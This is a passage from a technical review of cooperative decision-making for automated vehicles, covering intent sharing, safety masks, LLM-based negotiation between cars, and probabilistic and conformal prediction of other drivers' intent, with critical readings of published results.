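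Fan and colleagues also tested their method without the exchange of intentions, a comparison missing for IntNet. With everything else kept the same, the share of vehicles involved in a collision rose from 0.10% to 1.22% (from about 4 to 49 of the 4,050 vehicles in the test). These rates aren't directly comparable with IntNet's, which count episodes. Four vehicles could mean two crashes in 45 episodes, or about 4%. A controller built on simple rules also had few collisions (0.20%) and got every vehicle through, but vehicles took 97 seconds on average to cross, compared with 35 with the learned method. These results suggest that learning mainly saves time compared with cautious rules.

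Some messages give values for possible actions instead of a plan. In *Learning-based cooperative decision-making and control for multiple autonomous vehicles in unsignalized intersections* (2025), a car sends its neighbour a number for each action the neighbour might take, showing how much the sender stands to gain overall. The cars repeat the exchange until the numbers settle, and each then picks the action with the highest total value. These numbers resemble the costs in ETSI's messages, but they come from a shared model instead of each manufacturer's own formula.

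### Masking unsafe actions inside the policy

Parada and colleagues want safety to emerge from coordination "rather than relying on hard constraints". Other researchers add such constraints through action masking, which removes unsafe actions from the policy's options before it chooses. Masking is practical when a car has only a few manoeuvres to check. An external monitor, by contrast, overrides a plan after the policy has made it.

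In *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues, 2022), an automated car predicts the motion of nearby vehicles over the next four seconds and computes the time to collision at each step. It rejects an action if the time to collision is critically low at any step, or if the average, weighted towards the near future, is too low. It then tries its next-best action. During training, each rejected action also earns a negative reward, so the policy learns to stop proposing it. If the car rejects every action, it takes the one with the best safety score, which may still be dangerous. Crashes occurred in 0.31% of highway episodes, 1.04% of merging episodes and 11.10% of intersection episodes.

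Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that their cars always kept a safe distance in simulation. Their mask allows an action only if it keeps the car more than a set distance from the vehicles ahead until the car stops or takes another action. If no action passes, the car makes an emergency stop. Their reward has no penalty for collisions, so safety depends entirely on the mask. Their definition of a safe distance covers only vehicles ahead, so an emergency stop is safe only if the driver behind has left enough room.

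How many actions a mask blocks depends on how it predicts the movement of other vehicles. The review *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one design that blocks a lane change if it would cross any position the surrounding vehicles could reach in the worst case, and that falls back to adaptive cruise control if no actions are left. Another design uses the probable positions of other vehicles, so its guarantees are only probabilistic. Worst-case masks give a stronger guarantee, but they may block nearly every action in dense traffic.

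Masks that check each car separately can also let two cars on either side of an empty lane move into it at once, because each check shows the lane is free. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a per-car mask as only one of two safety layers on each lane change, and a further rule blocks lane changes that bring too little benefit.

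The masks of Valiente and of Han rely on positions and predicted motion, and neither seems to use another car's stated intent to decide what is safe. If so, a false message can lead a car to choose poorly among the permitted actions, but it cannot make a forbidden action available. This looks like a sensible way to limit how much safety depends on stated intent. The car still depends on its own predictions, though, and Valiente's intersection results show how far those can fall short.

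### Late and lost messages

Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet with delayed or lost messages, leaving that for future work. In Fan and colleagues' tests, delaying messages about intent by 30 to 180 milliseconds made little difference, and neither did dropping 10% to 50% of them in a separate test. Delaying or dropping messages about position and speed had a larger effect, but mostly on crossing time.

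As in the lane-change negotiations, this robustness comes largely from repetition. At 50 km/h, a car takes about four seconds to cover the 55 metres before the stop line, and it revises its decision every tenth of a second. It keeps the last intention it received until a new one arrives. Fan and colleagues have not yet tested the method with loss patterns recorded on real radios, which often lose several messages in a row.

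Researchers can also train policies to handle bad connections. *DCT-MARL* (2025) lets each car in a simulated platoon observe the current delay and its own recent control actions, and changes which cars exchange messages as their connections change. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains policies with a safety shield and delays that vary between zero and five steps. Longer fixed delays still lowered performance. Removing the shield made training unstable, which suggests that such constraints can help a policy learn as well as protect it afterwards.

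### Partners from another training run

IntNet's equations use one set of network weights for every automated car, so each car in the tests cooperated with cars running the same network. Cars from different manufacturers would not have this advantage.

Part of the problem is driving style. Self-play, in which one policy drives all the cars, is now a common way to train driving policies at scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that such policies overfit to the traffic they trained with and perform worse when the mix of drivers changes. More training does not necessarily fix their habits. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from a policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play. Most failures that remain in such well-trained policies are timeouts, in which a car keeps yielding or gets stuck in a deadlock. The researchers restarted from a point before each failure,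 had the same policy drive more cautiously or more aggressively, and trained it on the attempts that succeeded without causing new crashes for others. This resolved a substantial share of the timeouts with 1% more training.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired policies from separate training runs, a test known as cross-play, and also ran them against recordings of human drivers. The gains from its training method held up in both tests. But the paired policies differed only in their random seed and shared a design and a reward, so they were more alike than two manufacturers' cars would be.

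Sudden human behaviour is harder for these vehicles to handle. When Fan and colleagues combined heavy traffic, mostly aggressive human drivers and abrupt manoeuvres such as forced lane changes, 8.42% of vehicles were in collisions, compared with 0.10% in heavy traffic alone. Exchanging intentions cannot help much here, because the human-driven vehicles do not share theirs.

Learned message codes transfer to unfamiliar partners less well than driving habits do. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) trained simulated vehicles to develop their own codes, then tried to pair codes from separate training runs. It describes the codes as "individually excellent and jointly unreadable". Even with the best translation the researchers could construct, at least 77% of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners remained.

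One remedy is to fix the meaning of messages before training. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that independently trained models could exchange messages directly if they had learned from the same public definitions, but that giving them the same narrow channel was not enough. IntNet's encoded observations are a private code, but its projected fingerprints have a public meaning. Another manufacturer's car could read "60% slow down", though it would still need to know how hard the sending car brakes.

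## Vehicles that negotiate in natural language

Ordinary words have shared meanings, which learned message codes lack. Several research groups have therefore connected simulated cars to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to read and write sentences, and let the cars negotiate in words who goes first. A sentence can express almost anything, but it takes time to produce and can be ambiguous.

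### The case for sentences

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, argue that language should be the main channel between vehicles. For example, a car could announce that it is slowing down because a cyclist on the right shoulder looks unsteady. The message conveys what the car has seen, what it will do and why in under 100 bytes, while the same information would take megabytes as raw sensor data. Cars could instead share the internal numbers of their perception networks, but small differences in training can make one car's numbers misleading to another, and the error may go unnoticed. Cars can also use language to describe things that no engineer planned for, such as fragile cargo that prevents hard braking.

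Critics object that words like "nearby" are imprecise. Gao and colleagues reply that messages can include numbers when necessary, but many don't need them. A car that learns of a pedestrian in front of a black SUV can slow down without knowing the exact distance. This is a good answer for warnings, because slowing down is sensible under almost any reading of the message. It is weaker for a merge, where the ramp car has to enter a particular gap at a particular time.

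They argue that the delay comes from the language model, and that cars increasingly carry such models anyway. But negotiation adds work because each car has to take a turn, and each turn has to wait for the one before. They also accept that a system open to anyone who can form a sentence is easier to manipulate, and suggest copying human habits, such as obeying a police officer but not a five-year-old. A sentence does not prove who sent it, though, so it would still have to be sent inside an authenticated message. They accept, too, that cars may sometimes need to send exact numbers alongside the words.

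### Sharing sentences without negotiating

*LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same group, tests part of this case. Each car uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to describe the scene, the important objects, its route and its intentions. It sends this text with its position and speed. The receiving car's model reads the message and outputs a speed and a steering curve. The cars state their intentions but do not negotiate over them.

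The tests covered ten scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with two connected cars in each. A score of 100 means that a car finished its route without any penalty. The two cars scored 13.5 and 11.4 without messages, 35.1 and 42.8 with text messages of 1.8 kilobytes, and 15.3 and 31.3 with camera images of 43.1 kilobytes. Text gave higher scores than images with much less data, but the cars drove poorly even with text messages. Telling the model to avoid collisions improved its driving substantially, which suggests that it had little knowledge of the task.

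Gao and colleagues also paired cars that ran different models and exchanged text and images. A car using GPT-4o-mini improved from 16.7 to 51.9 when it cooperated with one using Llama 3.2. The Llama car improved only from 11.5 to 12.6 and completed less of its route, so a shared language evidently does not guarantee that both cars can use it.

### How CoLMDriver negotiates

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CoLMDriver*, a system that turns sensor data into steering. A slow process decides what the car should aim to do and negotiates with other cars, while a fast process perceives, plans and controls without waiting for the slow one.

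1. Each car's vision-language model proposes an intention. It receives the front camera image, a text description of nearby objects, the route direction and the speed. It picks one of six directions, such as a left lane change, and one of four speed commands: stop, slower, keep or faster.
2. The cars broadcast their waypoints, the positions they plan to pass through. Cars whose waypoints conflict form a group. If car A conflicts with B and B with C, all three join.
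3. The cars in a group take turns to send a message of at most 18 words. A small language model writes it, using the cars' speeds, positions and intentions, the conversation so far and a few traffic rules, such as that merging cars yield. Messages describe only changes in speed and contain no figures.
4. One car in the group acts as critic. Its language model reads the conversation and assigns each car one of the four speed commands. Each car's planner turns its command into new waypoints and sends them back. The critic calculates scores for safety and efficiency from these waypoints, and its language model rates from 0 to 100 how far the cars agree.
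5. If a score is too low, the critic's comments go into the next round. Once the cars agree, each passes its command to its waypoint planner, a neural network that combines the command with a map of the objects around the car. A controller then converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.

The critic therefore judges where the cars would actually go as well as what they wrote, and this makes a large difference to the results.

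### Results on InterDrive

Liu and colleagues also introduced InterDrive, a CARLA benchmark in which two to eight test cars follow conflicting routes through intersections, merges and lane changes. They run each of its 46 routes with and without additional vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which is probably why they count 92 tasks. A task succeeds if the test cars complete their routes without losing points for collisions.

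In *CoLMIN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) later tested a successor on the same scenarios. They argue that negotiations stall when each car offers only one plan, because a car turning left and a car going straight may each insist that the other yield. Their cars therefore propose several joint plans in each round. The table gives success rates in percent, first without and then with the additional traffic.

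| Method | All 46 routes | Intersections (18) | Merges (20) | Lane changes (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP (no cooperation) | 50 / 48 | 50 / 44 | 70 / 65 | 0 / 13 |
| Fixed traffic rules | 72 / 57 | 72 / 50 | 90 / 80 | 25 / 13 |
| CoLMDriver | 80 / 63 | 72 / 44 | 92 / 85 | 50 / 50 |
| CoLMIN | 81 / 67 | 78 / 53 | 90 / 85 | 63 / 63 |

Cooperation clearly helps, but negotiating in natural language has only a small advantage over fixed rules. With additional traffic, CoLMDriver succeeded on 29 routes and the rules on 26, and the rules did slightly better at intersections. Most of CoLMDriver's gain came from lane changes, of which there were only eight. Without additional traffic, CoLMDriver's reported overall success rate is 80%, but its category rates average 77% when weighted by the number of routes. Every other method's overall rate in that comparison matches its category rates, so the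 true gap may be nearer five points than eight.

Tests of CoLMDriver with parts removed show how much each part contributes. Without negotiation, 13% of tasks succeeded. When cars negotiated without forming groups, none succeeded because the cars kept stopping. Grouping raised the rate to 65%, still below the fixed priority rule. Adding the safety and efficiency scores raised it to 74%, and adding the agreement rating gave the full 80%. Negotiation outperformed the priority rule only when it was combined with a calculation of the cars' future positions.

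CoLMIN scores each plan on safety (50% of the total), agreement (30%) and efficiency (20%). Negotiation ends when a plan scores at least 0.85. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a plan needs a safety score of at least 0.7 to reach that threshold. If no plan reaches it within three rounds, the cars take the best plan found so far, with no minimum safety score.

### Practice, and when silence is better

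CoLMDriver's prompts give the cars traffic rules and a critic. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn to cooperate by practising together. Every half second of simulated time, each car reads a text description of what its sensors detect, then sends a message and chooses a command such as "slow down". After a run that fails through poor cooperation, the cars hold a debriefing in which one proposes a joint strategy, the others revise it, and each keeps a written summary for later runs. The cars practised for up to 60 runs per scenario.

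The table gives the percentage of cars that crashed in the three scenarios that required negotiation.

| Method | Overtaking | Highway merge | Highway exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, no practice | 90 | 100 | 33 |
| Talking, no practice | 88 | 67 | 53 |
| Silent, each car reflects alone | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Talking, each car reflects alone | 56 | 20 | 54 |
| Talking, with joint debriefing | 3 | 7 | 18 |

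When each car learned alone, cars that talked crashed more often than silent ones in all three scenarios. Joint debriefing reversed this, but the results varied a lot between the three training runs (18 ± 22% for the highway exit). In further merges with randomly placed cars, the debriefed cars crashed 24% of the time, compared with 9% for silent cars that learned by correcting their own past actions.

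Cui and colleagues describe two ways in which conversations failed before the cars had practised. Sometimes the cars did not make their needs clear or reach an agreement. At other times the messages made sense, but the receiving car ignored them when choosing its command. Collision and success rates do not distinguish between these failures, so we cannot tell how often each occurred. The 67% of unpractised cars that crashed in the merge reflects the combined effect of both failures and bad driving.

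The cars had trouble with complex messages, so the debriefings led to short signals such as "hold" and "go". People can still read these signals, but they are close to the fixed messages that natural language was supposed to improve on. The strategy for highway exits also gives the car's own observations priority over the messages it receives, much like ETSI's rule that a car must confirm a gap with its own sensors.

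### A roadside server that can refuse

The cars in these systems agree among themselves, but *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts a roadside server in charge. Each car's vision-language model writes an intent with four parts: a goal (such as reaching the rightmost lane), a manoeuvre class (such as a lane change), a time horizon and safety constraints. The car sends the server this intent, a snapshot of its surroundings and a plan in which each step gives a lane, a speed and a duration. It follows its previous plan until the server answers.

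A vision-language model on the server compares the request with the plans already in force and approves, revises or rejects it. The model's instructions give priority to emergency vehicles and then to whoever asked first. A fixed geometric check then examines any plan that the model has approved or revised. It finds a conflict if, at any moment *t'* in the plan, car *i* and another car *k* satisfy

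$$\ell_i(t') = \ell_k(t') \quad \text{and} \quad |s_i(t') - s_k(t')| < d_{\text{safe}}$$

where ℓ is a car's lane, *s* its position along the road and *d*<sub>safe</sub> the minimum gap. The server then rejects the plan, whatever the model decided. A mistake by the model can cause a needless refusal, but it cannot get a plan past this check.

The check places each car in one lane at a time, so a car halfway across a line counts in only one lane. It compares plans with other plans, so it does not cover a human driver who has not sent a plan or a car that departs from its plan. It also does not enforce the order of priority, which depends on the model following its instructions.

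The tests used two cars on a simulated straight four-lane highway, with no other traffic and ten runs per scenario. When one car had to cross to the far lane, MIND-CAVs took 29 seconds, compared with 39 to 41 for the alternatives. When the two cars had to cross in opposite directions, MIND-CAVs was still faster, but the cars came within 5 metres of each other as often as they did under every alternative, including the one in which they shared no intent. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested dense city traffic or perception errors, and that a language model's decisions have no formal guarantees. They also capped speeds at 50 km/h to stay within an outside model provider's usage limits.

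### A statement that does not match the trajectory

A car may write "I will move left" and then plan a path that goes elsewhere. The best evidence comes from models that drive a single car and write out their reasoning before they plan a trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction that such models stated with the side on which their planned path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, whose statements of left or right gave almost no information about where its path would end. The measure may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that moves around an obstacle and returns to its lane could count as a mismatch.

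Negotiation also requires that a change in a car's words change its motion. If a car plans to go ahead and then agrees to yield, its trajectory must change to match. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote AutoVLA's reasoning to state a different decision, its path changed less than when they deleted the reasoning. AutoVLA's actions usually match its stated decisions, but the statements apparently don't cause the actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly reports that driving models produced nearly identical trajectories for the same scene whether they were given reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), models often described better actions than they took.

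None of these models was negotiating with another car, so the rates may not apply to cars that do. CoLMDriver is probably less exposed, because its planner takes the agreed speed command as a direct input and was trained on examples that show the same scene under different commands. Another safeguard is to check, while driving, whether the car's planned trajectory matches its stated decision. *Commit2Drive* (2026) makes this check possible with a fixed rule that reads the decision implied by the trajectory.

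A plan that matches the statement may still change, because the model replans at every step. A receiver might also have to consider whether the statement was a bargaining position. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), the agents form private assessments as well as the positions they announce.

### Agreement on different readings

Two cars can also agree on a sentence but understand it differently. Suppose the highway car agrees to "slow down" for the ramp car. After three seconds of braking, it will be 4.5 metres further back than if it had held its speed if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and 13.5 metres further back if it brakes at 3. The difference is about two car lengths, and the ramp car could not tell from a reply of "agreed" which to expect.

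CoLMDriver's prompts define yielding inconsistently. The instructions for writing messages treat it as slowing down, but those for converting the conversation into commands require a yielding car to stop. A car that offers to slow down could therefore receive a command to stop in its lane. Within a group, one critic interprets the conversation for all the cars, so any misreading is at least consistent. Cars from different manufacturers would each apply their own interpretation, perhaps shaped by conflicting driving conventions.

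The safety score can catch this because it is computed from the waypoints the cars send back, whereas the agreement rating comes from a language model that is given only the conversation. This is a strong argument for attaching a trajectory to every agreement, as ETSI's proposed message does, and using sentences for requests and reasons.

### How long an answer takes

The cars in CoopReflect needed about ten seconds to reason through each half second of driving. A car on the highway would travel 280 metres in those ten seconds. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to copy the decisions without the reasoning. It took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor, with longer messages taking longer. It crashed less often than the original in some scenarios, but it was so cautious that it completed only 14% of the overtakes in which the road was clear.

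Mondal and colleagues estimate 335 milliseconds for an approval in MIND-CAVs and 690 for a revised plan, by adding up the time for each stage:

| Stage | Approval (ms) | Revised plan (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Car writes its intent and plan | 270 | 270 |
| Request travels to the server | 10 | 10 |
| Server's model answers | 45 | 400 |
| Answer travels back | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 335 | 690 |

These figures look optimistic. The server's model writes about 22 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so 45 milliseconds is enough for only one token. That leaves no time to read the request or to write the reason that the system records for later audits. The estimate for a revised plan assumes about ten tokens, and a 40-token plan would take 1.8 seconds. The request is about 200 kilobytes, which a fast 5G link can carry in 10 milliseconds. The 6-megabit radio assumed in the lane-change simulations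 would need about 270 milliseconds.

Conversations among several cars take longer still. If each message took 0.19 seconds, as with Cui's small model in the merge, three rounds among eight cars would last 4.6 seconds, not counting the critic's processing time. Liu and colleagues found that CoLMDriver's driving score fell by only 6.6% when the simulation included its delays, but they tested this on merges, where it performed best.

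Safety depends on the longest response time rather than the average. MIND-CAVs sets a time limit, after which the car keeps its lane, slows down and leaves a larger gap. That works on an open highway, but a car on a ramp cannot keep its lane past the end of the ramp. At 25 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 104 metres to stop. To be sure of stopping in time if no answer comes, it would have to ask about 121 metres before the end of the ramp with a 0.69-second limit, or about 354 metres before the end with a ten-second limit.

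## Inferring the intent of vehicles that do not announce it

An automated vehicle that queries another by radio may get no reply, since most vehicles on the road today cannot send one. It then has to infer the other driver's intent. Prediction software commonly assigns a probability to each manoeuvre the driver might choose, then predicts a trajectory for each.

### A probability for each manoeuvre

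At the merge, the highway car will either yield by making room or carry on. The ramp car starts with a prior probability that the highway car will yield, equal to how often drivers yield in similar situations, and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each observation.

Suppose 80% of highway drivers yield. Slowing is visible in 90% of those who yield and in 30% of those who don't, perhaps because of traffic ahead. Out of 100 drivers, 80 yield and 72 of them slow, while 20 carry on and 6 of them slow anyway. So 72 of the 78 drivers who slow are yielding:

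$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{slows})=\frac{0.9\times0.8}{0.9\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=\frac{0.72}{0.78}\approx 92\%$$

If the highway car holds its speed instead, the probability of yielding falls to 36% (8 of 22).

Slowing is three times as common among vehicles that yield as among those that don't, so seeing it triples the odds of yielding from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. Tripling the odds again at every sensor reading is an easy mistake that makes a predictor far too confident, because repeated readings of the same gentle braking are really only one piece of evidence. Ten such readings would raise the odds to about 236,000 to 1.

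Real systems use more clues. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a graph of which quantities influence which, to estimate whether a human driver will yield or pass during a lane change. *Intersection Navigation for Automated Vehicles* (Niklasson, 2018) compares a car's speed and position with typical profiles for each manoeuvre. A car that doesn't slow down before an intersection is probably going straight, and one that can no longer stop in time will enter the intersection whatever its driver intends. Planners seem to benefit from revising their estimates of other cars' intentions. They performed better when they did so in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), which ran 500 simulations each of an intersection and a merge.

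### Treating 92% as certain

A planner that treats a 92% chance that another car will yield as a certainty will be wrong in about one merge in 13. Suppose the ramp car plans to enter 15 metres ahead of the highway car and expects that car to brake at 2 metres per second squared for the next three seconds. If the highway car holds 28 metres per second instead, it will end up 9 metres further forward than planned. The gap will then be 6 metres and closing at 3 metres per second, so the cars will collide two seconds later unless one of them reacts.

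Most such errors will not end in a crash, because the ramp car replans many times a second and the other driver can brake. The larger problem is how the planner weighs the risk. If wrongly going ahead causes a loss *C* and waiting causes a loss *c*, the ramp car should go ahead only if 0.077 × *C* is less than *c*, which means *C* must be less than about 13 times *c*. A planner that treats yielding as certain multiplies *C* by zero, so it goes ahead even if the bad outcome is a fatal collision.

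*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) describes a common weakness in planners, which usually treat the predicted behaviour of human drivers as a fixed input and rarely quantify its uncertainty. One alternative is contingency planning, in which the car plans its next second or two to suit both things the other driver might do and commits to a response later. On a ramp, this works only while the car still has room to drop behind the other vehicle.

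### What learned predictors produce

Current predictors use one neural network for both stages. It takes a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby, and typically outputs six possible trajectories, each with a confidence score. The highway car might brake in one trajectory and continue without braking in another.

A network that predicts several possible trajectories is awkward to train because each recorded scene shows only one future. The usual method corrects only the guess closest to what happened, and the network then tends to produce several near-copies of the same trajectory. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) orders the guesses so that each depends on those before it. Training rewards the earliest guess that matches the real trajectory and pushes the others towards different behaviour.

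The table shows how well the models did on public benchmarks when allowed six guesses. The final error is the distance between the true end point and the nearest guessed end point.

| Benchmark | Miss rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, one road user | 14% | 1.26 m |
| Waymo 2024, one road user | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| Waymo 2025, interacting road users | 37.8% | 1.69 m |

The task in the last row is the closest to a merge. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* asks for the positions of two interacting road users over the next eight seconds, given one second of their movement. A model misses when none of its six joint predictions puts both road users close enough to their true positions, with a tolerance that depends on speed and on how far ahead the prediction reaches. The 37.8% miss rate is an average over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds, and is far below the 77.5% of Waymo's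 simple baseline. The model that achieved it won the 2025 contest. Waymo's *Challenges* states that the company is holding no formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

Two independent forecasts that each missed 12.4% of the time would both be right in about 77% of cases, but the joint forecast was right in only 62%. The joint forecast did worse partly because a single guess has to be right about both road users, and partly because Waymo picks these pairs for their interesting behaviour.

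These figures don't measure how often a predictor gets the order of vehicles wrong, since a forecast can miss by a few metres and still have the order right. But they overstate the predictor's accuracy for a planner, because they are based on the best of six guesses and a planner doesn't know in advance which one that is. Waymo uses only the ranking of the confidence scores and does not require them to add up to 1, so a planner can't use a score of 0.92 as a probability in the calculation above.

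Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that the benchmarks have distorted training. Some measures reward guesses that cluster around the most likely end point, others reward guesses that spread out, and researchers tune their models to one or the other. Knoche and colleagues instead train a model to give high probability to what happened, and only then choose the six guesses that suit each measure. Their method gave the best results on every measure in Waymo's motion-prediction benchmark. This is encouraging because a planner needs the probabilities much more than it needs six well-placed guesses.

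### When the forecast depends on the ego vehicle

So far the highway car has behaved as if the ramp car were not there. In dense traffic, this assumption leads to what roboticists call the frozen robot problem. Every forecast shows the gaps staying closed, so the ramp car waits indefinitely, although drivers would have made room if it had started to move.

The remedy is to ask, as *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) put it, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, build the forecast step by step. Leaving out the map and the earlier movements, which the model also uses, the probability of the other vehicles' future *Y*, given a candidate plan *X* for the ego vehicle, is

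$$p(Y_{1:T}\mid X_{0:T})=\prod_{k=1}^{T}p\big(Y_k\mid X_{0:k-1},\,Y_{0:k-1}\big)$$

At each step *k*, the other vehicles' next positions depend on everything they and the ego vehicle have done up to the previous step. The planner tries many plans, generates several possible responses to each and favours the plans with low expected cost.

This kind of forecast has its own bias. Because it treats the ego vehicle as acting and the others as responding, it tends to predict that the others will get out of the way. Mustafa and colleagues tested this in a simulated on-ramp merge, with 20 runs per method and other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

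| How the planner forecasts | Collisions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ego vehicle's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Uses only the plan chosen a moment ago | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Uses the single likeliest response to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Uses several responses, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Uses several responses, with probabilities updated along the plan | 0% | 8.3 s |

The three middle methods merged faster than the first but crashed more often, because they expected uncooperative drivers to yield. Considering several possible responses, and updating their probabilities along the plan, led to no crashes in 20 runs, though the true crash rate could still be above 10%. The average speed was about 2.5 metres per second, a tenth of the speed in the highway merge.

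The method also lets a car probe another driver's intent. If the ramp car signals and edges towards the lane, a driver who means to yield slows, and one who doesn't may speed up to close the gap. If this cuts the share of non-yielders who slow from 30% to 10%, the chance that a driver who slows won't yield falls from about 8% to 3%. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies probing to three types of driver (aggressive, neutral and cooperative).

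Probing also changes the behaviour that the car is trying to predict. If the ramp car expects the highway car to yield and moves over, the highway driver may brake only to avoid being hit, so the prediction comes true because the ramp car acted on it. If the ramp car expects the highway car to carry on and slows down, a driver who would have made room has no reason to, and that prediction also comes true. But if the highway driver sees the ramp car hesitate and brakes to let it in, the prediction is wrong, and both cars slow down as two IntNet cars might.

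Accurate yield predictions are weak evidence that a predictor understands other drivers, because drivers often yield to a car that pushes in. *Dynamic Inference* (2021), a theoretical paper on this kind of feedback, in which a car's actions affect the behavior it is predicting, suggests the heaviest penalty for predicting a yield that doesn't come, especially when the cars are close.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

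A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, drivers should yield in 92% of the cases where it gives a 92% chance of yielding. Engineers can check this against recorded traffic, but a network that fails the check is hard to fix by changing its internals.

Conformal prediction avoids the problem by using only the predictor's past errors. It works with any predictor, including a bad one, although a bad one gets a large region. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure:

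1. Run the predictor on *N* recorded cases that played no part in its training. For each case, note the largest distance between the predicted and the true path.
2. Sort these *N* errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and take the *k*-th smallest error as the radius *q*, where

$$q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

4. Keep the ego vehicle outside a region of radius *q*, plus the usual safety margin, around each new predicted path.

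With 99 recorded cases and a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same pool as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the radius.

The formula requires more recorded cases for a lower miss rate. A miss rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases, because *k* is larger than *N* with any fewer, which makes the radius infinite. A miss rate of one in a million needs about a million cases, all comparable with the one the car is about to meet.

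The regions can also be too big to use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used recorded city driving to calibrate a crude predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. The radius grew from about 1 metre for predictions half a second ahead to about 27 metres for predictions six seconds ahead. A ramp car that stayed 27 metres from every predicted position would rarely merge in busy traffic. Learned predictors should give smaller regions, but growth with prediction time is hard to avoid.

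The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose six cases in seven are straight driving, where the region holds 95% of the time, and the seventh is a turn, where it holds 60% of the time. The overall rate is exactly 90%, even though the region is much less reliable for turning cars.

### Why future cases have to resemble past ones

The argument about rankings assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could swap places with any recorded case without changing the odds. Data from one kind of traffic may not meet this condition in another, and the size of the effect depends on what has changed. In the same study of city driving, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore changed the 90th-percentile error by only 0.2 metres, from about 24 metres. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns was harder. A method that corrects for the change brought the average rate back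 to 90.5%, against a target of 90%, but the engineers had to know which change to correct for.

The ego vehicle's own driving can break the condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Records of such crossings are poor evidence of what pedestrians do when the car accelerates. If a smaller region leads the car to drive more boldly, the errors used to compute that region no longer apply. They therefore change the car's plan in small steps, collect new data after each step and enlarge the region by the most that other people's paths could have shifted in response. The guarantee then depends on an assumed limit to how strongly people react, which is hard to justify for real drivers.

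### When the other car is automated too

Most driving data shows human drivers, so a predictor trained on it learns human habits. Other automated cars may behave differently. Suppose the highway car is automated and its software slows for any merging vehicle as a precaution, even when it intends to go first. Among such cars that carry on, 80% might visibly slow, compared with 30% of human drivers. Once the car slows, the true probability that it will yield is 82%, but the ramp car still calculates 92%. The ramp car is therefore wrong more than twice as often as its estimate implies, and it has no indication of the error.

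Human drivers vary, so errors in predicting them are spread across many drivers and places, whereas cars with identical software may all do the same unexpected thing every time they are in the same situation. A software update can also change a whole fleet's behavior at once and make the calibration data out of date.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated three vehicles that each predicted the others' positions and avoided a region around each prediction. The regions were calibrated to miss the true position 10% of the time, using data from vehicles that did not yet avoid such regions. Once all three vehicles did, they moved differently, and the true position fell outside the region 40.4% of the time. A vehicle outside its region has not necessarily hit anything, and only 2.3% of runs had a collision, compared with 35.2% when the vehicles used no regions.

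When only one of two vehicles used the regions, the regions were instead too large. They missed 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes deadlocked as a result. Binny and Dixit then retrained and recalibrated the predictor over several rounds, each time on data from the vehicles' latest behaviour. With three vehicles, this cut the misses to 7.1% and the collisions to zero. A company could do the same in simulation or with its own fleet, but it can't expect a competitor to leave its software unchanged in the meantime. The vehicles were simple models crossing a small open area, so the percentages may not carry over to roads.

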